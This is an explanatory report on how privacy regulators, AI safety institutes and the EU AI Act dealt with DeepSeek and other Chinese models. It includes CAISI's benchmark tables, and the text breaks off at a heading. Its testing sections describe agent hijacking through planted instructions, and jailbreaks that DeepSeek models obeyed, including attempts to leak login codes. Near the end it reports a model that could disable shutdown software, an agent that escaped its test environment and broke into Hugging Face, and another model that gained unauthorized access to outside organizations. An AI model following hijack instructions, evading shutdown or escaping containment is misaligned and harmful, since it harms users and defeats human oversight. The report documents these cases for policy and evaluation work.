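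The commission wanted DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent, publish a privacy policy in Korean, appoint a local representative and accept follow-up audits. Accounts differ on how binding these demands were. IAPP calls them a corrective order, while CADE's *Privacy violations* refers to a corrective recommendation. DeepSeek had already stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, and downloads resumed in late April.

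### Berlin asks Apple and Google to remove the app

Each German state has its own data protection commissioner. On May 6, 2025, Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to remove its app from the German app stores, stop transferring data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers, but DeepSeek did none of these.

Kamp relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR. The EU has never declared that China protects personal data adequately, so a company that sends data there needs other legal guarantees, such as rights that users can enforce. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not shown that it offered equivalent protection, and noted that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies.

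She could have fined DeepSeek, but decided against it because she had no way to enforce a fine in China, according to a report in The Edge Singapore (2025). Instead she used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its Article 16 lets people and organizations report illegal content to a platform, which must then review the report and decide what to do. On June 27 her office reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google, as BlnBDI's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025) announced. (BlnBDI is the office's German abbreviation.)

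Both companies refused to block the app. PulseZ's *Berlin pushes back* reports that it was still available in August and that Google had said, "We don't intend to remove the app." BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, states that the office would file a complaint with both companies and might then go to an out-of-court dispute body. The report mentions no changes by DeepSeek to the product.

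The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarizes the legal scholar Theodore Christakis's objections to the case. He argues that Article 46 is the wrong ground, because a user in Berlin typing something directly into a Chinese company's app does not count as a "transfer" under the EDPB's own guidelines. Kamp's case may be somewhat stronger than this suggests, because she also objected to DeepSeek passing the data to other Chinese firms that process it.

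Christakis's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an Article 16 notice is not binding and leaves Apple and Google to settle a difficult question of privacy law. As a last resort against uncooperative companies with no EU office, he would prefer a formal order under Article 9 of the DSA, which a company can appeal. The refusals support his view that a notice was too weak.

### When a model itself contains personal data

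All four cases were mainly about what companies did with data. But a language model can memorize parts of its training text, so the right prompt may extract someone's address or medical history. The model itself may therefore count as personal data, in which case everyone who runs a copy may have duties under the GDPR.

While dealing with Meta's plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts, the Irish authority asked the EDPB when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The resulting opinion of December 17, EDPB (2024), also covers the legal basis for training and what follows when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. Under the opinion, a regulator should treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from its parameters or that ordinary queries would bring such data out. The regulator should take into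 account the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* stresses that this is a case-by-case judgment.

Unlawful training does not automatically make later use of a model unlawful. If the developer properly anonymized the model, the original violation need not affect its deployment, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*. If personal data remain in it, regulators have to look at the circumstances. A company that deploys someone else's model should check beforehand whether the developer trained it lawfully. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* suggests that such companies also seek contractual protection in case a regulator later finds against the developer.

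This advice is hard to follow for a German hospital using a foreign model, because developers often reveal little about their training data and someone who downloads free weights usually cannot negotiate a contract. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the opinion also omits several relevant subjects, including automated decisions and highly sensitive data such as health records.

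The European Commission has proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reports that the EDPB resisted this change. A narrower definition could put more models outside the GDPR.

### Dangerous capabilities and downloaded weights

These regulators read privacy policies, checked app stores and traced where data went. None based its case on tests of what a model could do, since privacy law covers only the handling of personal data. The Garante came closest to the safety institutes' concerns when it looked at children and at false statements about people.

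The orders also applied to services, but datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that anyone could download and modify DeepSeek's model and its code. A firm in Milan could therefore run the model on its own servers after the ban. That would remove the main objection in Berlin, since users' data would no longer go to China. The firm would have its own duties under the GDPR, but the regulation would generally not apply to someone running the model at home for private purposes.

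Regulators can sometimes order a company to destroy a model. In January 2025 South Korea's commission ordered the destruction of a scoring model that the Chinese payment company Alipay had built with personal information obtained without consent (PIPC, 2025). Such an order works if the company has the only copy. BlnBDI acknowledges that removing one person's data from a large language model may require deleting or retraining the whole model, including every copy already in circulation, so it wants developers to respect people's objections before training begins.

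### Whether the sanctions worked

The best argument for using privacy law is that other public bodies had even weaker powers. The safety institutes could not compel developers to do anything, and the EU's AI Act did not yet bind developers of general-purpose models when Italy and South Korea acted. Many governments only barred DeepSeek from their officials' devices. By contrast, the Garante got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks.

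The Irish authority also achieved results without imposing fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes how, after talks with the authority in 2024, Meta paused its training plans for almost a year and then resumed with better notices and an easier way to object. Also in 2024, the authority went to court to stop the social network X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies are American but had European operations that they presumably wanted to protect.

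Fines were much less effective. A court annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI, and Berlin did not try to impose one on DeepSeek. Regulators' leverage came mostly from the prospect that a company would lose access to a market, and it depended on how much the company wanted to be there. DeepSeek rejected the GDPR in response to Italy, then accepted a recommendation from South Korea about two weeks later, so the strength of the legal order does not explain its behavior. It may have valued the Korean market more, or found the Korean demands easier to meet.

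## 2025: new mandates and the first official tests of Chinese models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at an apparently much lower cost. Investors were so surprised that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

Privacy regulators did not test R1's capabilities. The British and American institutes had the staff to do this and needed no access agreement for R1, but their published pre-deployment tests had covered only American models.

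The US center seems to have started at once. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department says that the center tested R1 within a week of its release, and that the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. This is one person's account, in an article that argues for more testing of Chinese models, but it fits the dates. The center published its evaluation of R1 on September 30, after DeepSeek had released two newer models. Although the center had no developer to negotiate with, it apparently had to wait for the Commerce Department before it could publish.

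### Britain narrows its institute's scope

On February 14, 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of children.

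The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is partly true, although the founding paper of 2023 also included a commitment to test for harm to society. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that other programs in his department would deal with bias.

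The letter also contains the clearest British instruction on foreign models. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The instruction had little visible effect at first. According to Just Security, the institute first published a standalone assessment of a Chinese model in 2026, when it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It may have tested others privately, since it often withholds results that bear on national security.

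Critics worried more about what the institute would stop doing. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, said the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias and might leave a range of harms unaddressed. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of AI. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks.

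### The US center takes on "adversary AI systems"

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, although the center had never had the power to limit anyone.

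The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept much of the center's existing work. The center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also assess the abilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", track the use of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". The 2024 strategy had included support for other institutions working on AI safety. The 2025 statement does not include this task, and the international work it lists consists of defending American interests and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of AI standards.

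In July the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center more specific instructions. The text in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) tells it to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to withhold them. A separate passage, described in Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, asks the center and the national security agencies to evaluate biosecurity and the use of foreign AI systems in the United States, among other subjects.

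The same plan ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk, although CSET points out that the guidance does not specifically mention misinformation. It also told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". But its instruction that the center publish political tests applied only to models from China.

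### How the US center tested DeepSeek

The September 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that the center used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance.

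The center later republished many of the scores with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released that November. The republished scores are percentages of tasks solved and do not include GPT-5-mini's.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
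| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
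| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

CAISI defines *agent hijacking* as hiding malicious instructions in material that a model working as an agent will read, such as an email or a website, so that it abandons its user's task and does something harmful. To test for this, the center used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. AgentDojo has four simulated settings (an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank), each with tools the agent can use, according to an earlier CAISI account of its methods. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, plants the attacker's instructions in the data, and checks whether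 the agent carries them out.

Agents based on R1-0528, which the center considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey the attacker than agents based on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details in the simulation. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models. These underlying rates are more useful than the ratio, because a small change in such a low American rate can halve or double the ratio.

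In the simpler jailbreak test, the center made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of them, and the American comparison models to 8 percent. The requests included some for help with hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, according to Just Security.

The center built its own test of political censorship because no standard one existed. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which the center asked in English and Chinese. Graders checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Communist Party's positions. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated such claims in 5 percent of its English responses and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American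 models. According to NIST's summary, DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as American models. That fairly describes the Chinese results, but in English the gap was only two or three percentage points.

The center compared the cost of completing whole tasks, including retries and calls to other software, rather than list prices. It paired V3.1 with GPT-5-mini because the two performed similarly. GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks.

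### The choice of comparison models

NIST's headline finding is that DeepSeek lags behind American models, and Lutnick went further, saying "American AI dominates". The result depends heavily on which American model is compared with DeepSeek. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight benchmarks in the table, but Opus 4 beat it on only five and gpt-oss on only two, both tests of hacking skills. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic outperformed DeepSeek in every test, which is true only of the best American score on each test.

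A company that wants to run a model on its own servers cannot choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the relevant comparison for V3.1 is gpt-oss. V3.1 scored 12 points higher than gpt-oss on fixing software problems and 8 points higher on graduate-level science. It led by only one or two problems in each of the two mathematics contests. For a buyer who is happy with a hosted service, GPT-5 is a fair comparison, and it beat V3.1 by a wide margin in hacking and software engineering.

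CAISI later reviewed its own tests and found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online. It found none for R1 or R1-0528. If the published score counted all three in full, removing them would reduce GPT-5's lead over V3.1 by 7.5 points, from 33.5 to 26.

The cost result is less reliable because it comes from a single pair of models. Prices also change, and several companies may host the same open-weight model at different rates. Still, the result shows that a low price per word of output can mislead buyers if the model needs more attempts to finish a task.

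The most forceful critic was Hartford, a developer who makes AI models with their safeguards removed. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the evaluation "a political hit piece" and complains that the center used private benchmarks nobody else can check. The complaint has some merit, although testers have good reason to keep some questions private. He is wrong that the center compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since it included gpt-oss. But it left out older American models, which could have shown whether DeepSeek's weaknesses were normal for a developer at its stage.

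Hartford also objects that the center did not test American models for American bias. This matters most to readers outside the United States and China. Lutnick concluded from the evaluation that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but GPT-5 is also foreign in Germany or Kenya. An official there can use the hijacking results directly, while the political results cover only Chinese influence and the official may be worried about American influence too.

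### Downloaded weights and the hosted app

The center ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers instead of using DeepSeek's app. This was a sensible way to test the model that American firms were downloading, but most ordinary users get R1 through the app or website, which adds its own filters.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of R1 through DeepSeek's own programming interface, using 646 politically sensitive topics in Mandarin. For some topics, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". When DW asked DeepSeek's app in English about the camps in Xinjiang, the app displayed a 677-word answer that mentioned mass detention and torture, then deleted it two seconds later.

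Moving a DeepSeek model to an American server removes these filters but leaves some of the censorship in place. *R1dacted* (2025) reports censorship in R1's weights. It also reports that V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, censored about 13 percent of 10,030 prompts when run on Microsoft's cloud. The researchers had collected those prompts because R1 tended to censor them. These findings contradict some early observers, who thought the filters were the whole explanation. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, had stated that censorship appeared to be absent when people ran R1 locally.

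The difference between the app and the weights may help explain why two American government bodies published such different figures. In April 2025 a House of Representatives committee reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85 percent of responses to suit the Communist Party, according to Taipei Times (2025). The center's highest figure for V3.1 was 12 percent. The committee counted suppressed answers and described automatic filtering, while the center counted misleading claims in answers from a model it ran itself. The center's count presumably leaves out censorship in the form of refusals, such as a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

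Testing downloaded weights also affects the security comparison. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as hosted services, whose providers can add filters around the models. DeepSeek's models had only the safeguards from their training. CAISI warns in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that tests through a Chinese developer's own service might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". This warning partly answers Hartford's complaint that the DeepSeek report blurred the app and the downloaded model, although it came nine months later.

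### Weak safeguards and signs of intent

CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, distinguishes the risks posed by any capable model with poor safeguards from those created by China's political system. This distinction is useful for interpreting the DeepSeek results, which include both kinds of risk.

The hijacking and jailbreak findings belong mainly in the first group. A model that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is dangerous to its user, but nothing in these results suggests that DeepSeek wanted it to behave that way. Hartford's simpler explanation is that the company spent less on safety training, and tests of later Chinese models support it. When the center tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak. It still helped with tasks that involved building working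 exploits. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model also had stronger controls than earlier versions, but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

The importance of jailbreak resistance depends on who is using the model. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on downloaded weights benefits from a model that refuses malicious requests, but a criminal with the same weights can remove the refusals, as the center acknowledged in its GLM-5.2 report. The 94 percent figure, like the figures for gpt-oss, is therefore a better guide to the bank's risk than to what the criminal could do with the model.

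Censorship is harder to attribute to neglect. Hartford argues that a model trained on Chinese text will naturally reflect Chinese views, and also mentions China's censorship laws. The laws are the stronger explanation, because official Chinese guidance calls for developers to check their models' output for forbidden political content. A company that wants to operate in China therefore has good reason to train its models to avoid such content. That suggests deliberate censorship for a domestic market, but does not by itself show a plan to influence people abroad.

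The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet, according to Just Security. Someone could have trained R1 to do this, but it could also be a side effect of training it to treat those subjects as undesirable. Either way, the effect matters to a software company, which would have to test for it separately because ordinary coding benchmarks do not mention these subjects.

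NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation does not report any backdoors. Hartford takes this as vindication and invites readers to run the weights locally and watch their network traffic, which he says will show that the model sends nothing to China. Weights cannot transmit data by themselves, as he says, but his test would not reveal a backdoor that nobody had triggered. Agents with access to a user's email gave away login details in the center's simulations, and his test does not cover them.

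### Kimi K2 Thinking and the question of language

CAISI's next evaluation took much less time. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI published its results on December 12. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. The table above mostly supports this, although Kimi scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and had the highest score of all seven models in one mathematics contest. A month after its release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age.

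The main addition was a censorship test in four languages. It used more questions than the DeepSeek evaluation, so the scores from the two tests are not comparable. In Chinese, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528's. In English, they agreed with about 7 percent. The center found very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

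This pattern is some evidence against Moonshot having built the model to persuade foreigners, because such a model would presumably be at least as slanted in the languages foreigners use. It fits better with compliance with domestic rules. It is also in tension with Just Security's claim that the center has found political alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. Later tests may have found such a trend, but the December 2025 results do not show one.

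### Estonia and Taiwan run their own tests

The intelligence services of two smaller countries examined Chinese models, which they could do without the developers' cooperation. Both asked about subjects that the American tests had little reason to cover.

Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about Estonian history and security in English and Chinese, and compared some of the answers with those of Western systems. Its report, *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, found that DeepSeek's answers were fairly neutral on older events, such as the restoration of independence in 1991, but became more evasive as the questions approached the present. DeepSeek would not discuss a Chinese ambassador's 2023 remark that former Soviet republics lack effective status under international law. When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China,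 about 80 percent of the answer consisted of official Chinese positions. One answer used the word "we" when describing China's policy.

The service concludes that Beijing aims to plant a distorted view of the world in the West. The examples show that DeepSeek omits facts important to Estonians, but they are weaker evidence of Beijing's aims, because a model trained on government press conferences might well reproduce their wording anyway. The service also does not say how many questions it asked or how often it repeated them. In another audit, a group called Policy Genome put seven questions about the war to six models. According to StopFake, DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian ones endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, so the service's test in English and Chinese may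 have missed the language that matters most there.

In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published the results of a broader inspection of five Chinese products, DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. It conducted the inspection under the island's intelligence law with two police and investigation agencies. Inspectors checked the apps against a government security standard with 15 indicators, covering matters such as excessive permissions and data sharing. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Tongyi failed 11 indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. Common problems included requesting location data, collecting screenshots and making users accept unreasonable privacy terms.

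The bureau judged the models' answers against ten indicators from Taiwan's AI evaluation center. It found that the models called Taiwan a province of China, avoided words such as "democracy", readily produced defamatory content and could, in some circumstances, help an attacker run code on another computer. The published results are best read as a list of problems. They don't include how often the models did these things or a comparison with American apps, many of which also collect location data, so they can't show how much worse the Chinese products are.

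Still, the Taiwanese inspection tested the apps people install on their phones, whereas the US center had tested model weights, which do not collect user data. DeepSeek had the fewest violations of the five apps, yet it was the only one Taiwan had barred from government devices. That ban came nine months before the inspection.

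## 2025 and 2026: laws that reach developers abroad

Testers in Washington, Tallinn and Taipei could examine Chinese models without anyone's permission, but they could not make a developer fix the problems they found. By 2026 the EU and South Korea had passed laws in which they claimed this power over developers anywhere in the world. Japan had passed a law without penalties. China had required companies to assess and register public chatbots since 2023.

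A statute can bind a company with no office in the country by regulating what the company does there, such as offering a model to residents. Enforcing the statute is harder because courts generally do not collect fines for foreign regulators. A penalty therefore has little effect on a developer that keeps its staff and money at home. The EU and South Korean laws require some foreign developers to appoint a local representative so that the regulator has someone nearby to deal with.

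### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, and takes effect in stages. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's copy of the provision, shows that the act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The provider is usually the developer. Supplying a model for free also counts when it is part of a commercial activity, so a company can come under the act by posting weights for Europeans to download.

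The act's thresholds depend on the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the European Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Commission guidance describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission can designate a smaller model for other reasons, such as its number of users.

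A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training data. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The further training that turned V3 into R1 probably added too little to bring the total up to the threshold. R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, therefore used too little computation for the act to presume that it posed a systemic risk.

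### Duties since August 2025

Since August 2, 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had four duties under *Article 53* of the amended EU AI Act (European Commission edition). The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

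Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models and the hardware they run on, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Under the exemption, Europe would require the developer of a new open-source model of R1's size to have only a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data, even though the US center found agents built on an updated R1 very easy to hijack. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025, including R1, have until August 2, 2027, to meet even these requirements.

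### The local representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, in writing, before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule, and Friedl (2025) notes that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the EU's rules on medical devices use the same mechanism. The open-source exemption also covers this duty, unless the models present systemic risks (*Article 54*).

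The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps copies for ten years, responds to the AI Office and helps with investigations. According to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, a guide to the rule, a representative who suspects the provider is breaking the law must resign and tell the AI Office why. This could give the office an early warning, but it would also leave the office without a contact for the provider in Europe.

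Having a representative does not guarantee that the developer will comply. The act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the provider, and the representative may be a service firm that holds none of the provider's money. The Digital Services Act is stricter, because regulators can hold the representative itself liable under Article 13.

### From a letter to a recall

The European Commission enforces the rules for AI models itself through the AI Office, so a foreign developer does not face 27 national regulators. The Commission can start by asking for documents. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act requires it to state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request, and to warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

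The AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. Article 92 of the act allows the European Commission to appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and may have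 to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

Those terms are far better than the ones the British and American institutes had in 2024. For example, a tester who needs a version without safeguards could argue that refusals are a constraint the provider has to remove. Switching off the logs would stop a developer from seeing the test questions and training its next model on them.

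As a final step under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It may talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

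A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the offense to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

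The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the act. Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission this power, so a company facing an interim ban might argue in court that the Commission had gone further than the legislators allowed.

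### Dates that moved and dates that did not

In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety laws got until August 2, 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards were late and some member states had not yet set up their authorities.

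The amendment did not postpone enforcement of the model rules, and the Commission gained the power to investigate breaches and impose fines on August 2, 2026. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties had already applied for a year by then.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more responsibility for chatbots. The office now generally supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying model. It has the powers of a product safety regulator over these systems, and for a foreign app those may matter more than the office's powers over the model.

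### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last meant only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 53 a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, along with the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No Chinese developers were on the list.

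The Omnibus states that the codes have "limited legal effect" and that signing one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. Still, a signatory has at least told the AI Office how it plans to comply, whereas the office has no such information from DeepSeek.

### The first four months of enforcement

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The right to inspect a model at employee level is of limited use without people who know what to look for, although the office can hire outside experts.

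The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that acts as local representative for model developers, and so has a close view of the process and a commercial interest in it.

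The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission can send another request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

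The Commission did not name the companies it had written to. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the first requests went mainly to firms not yet talking informally to the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

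OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026). The Commission was investigating two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026).

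These cases may depend on a gap in the act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this puts the escapes outside the Commission's authority. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that hardly fits a break-in. The Commission has a better argument if the company was already selling the model involved, or if the incident reveals weak security around models the company sells. If the lawyers are right, the EU could recall a model that did harm after its release but could do little about a more capable one that escaped before release.

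European officials have also begun testing models. By September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. He does not attribute this to an Article 92 order, and the companies may have agreed to it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the AI Office briefed the act's advisory forum on its enforcement work, and that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these accounts mentions a fine, a compulsory evaluation or an order to withdraw a model.

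### South Korea's AI Basic Act

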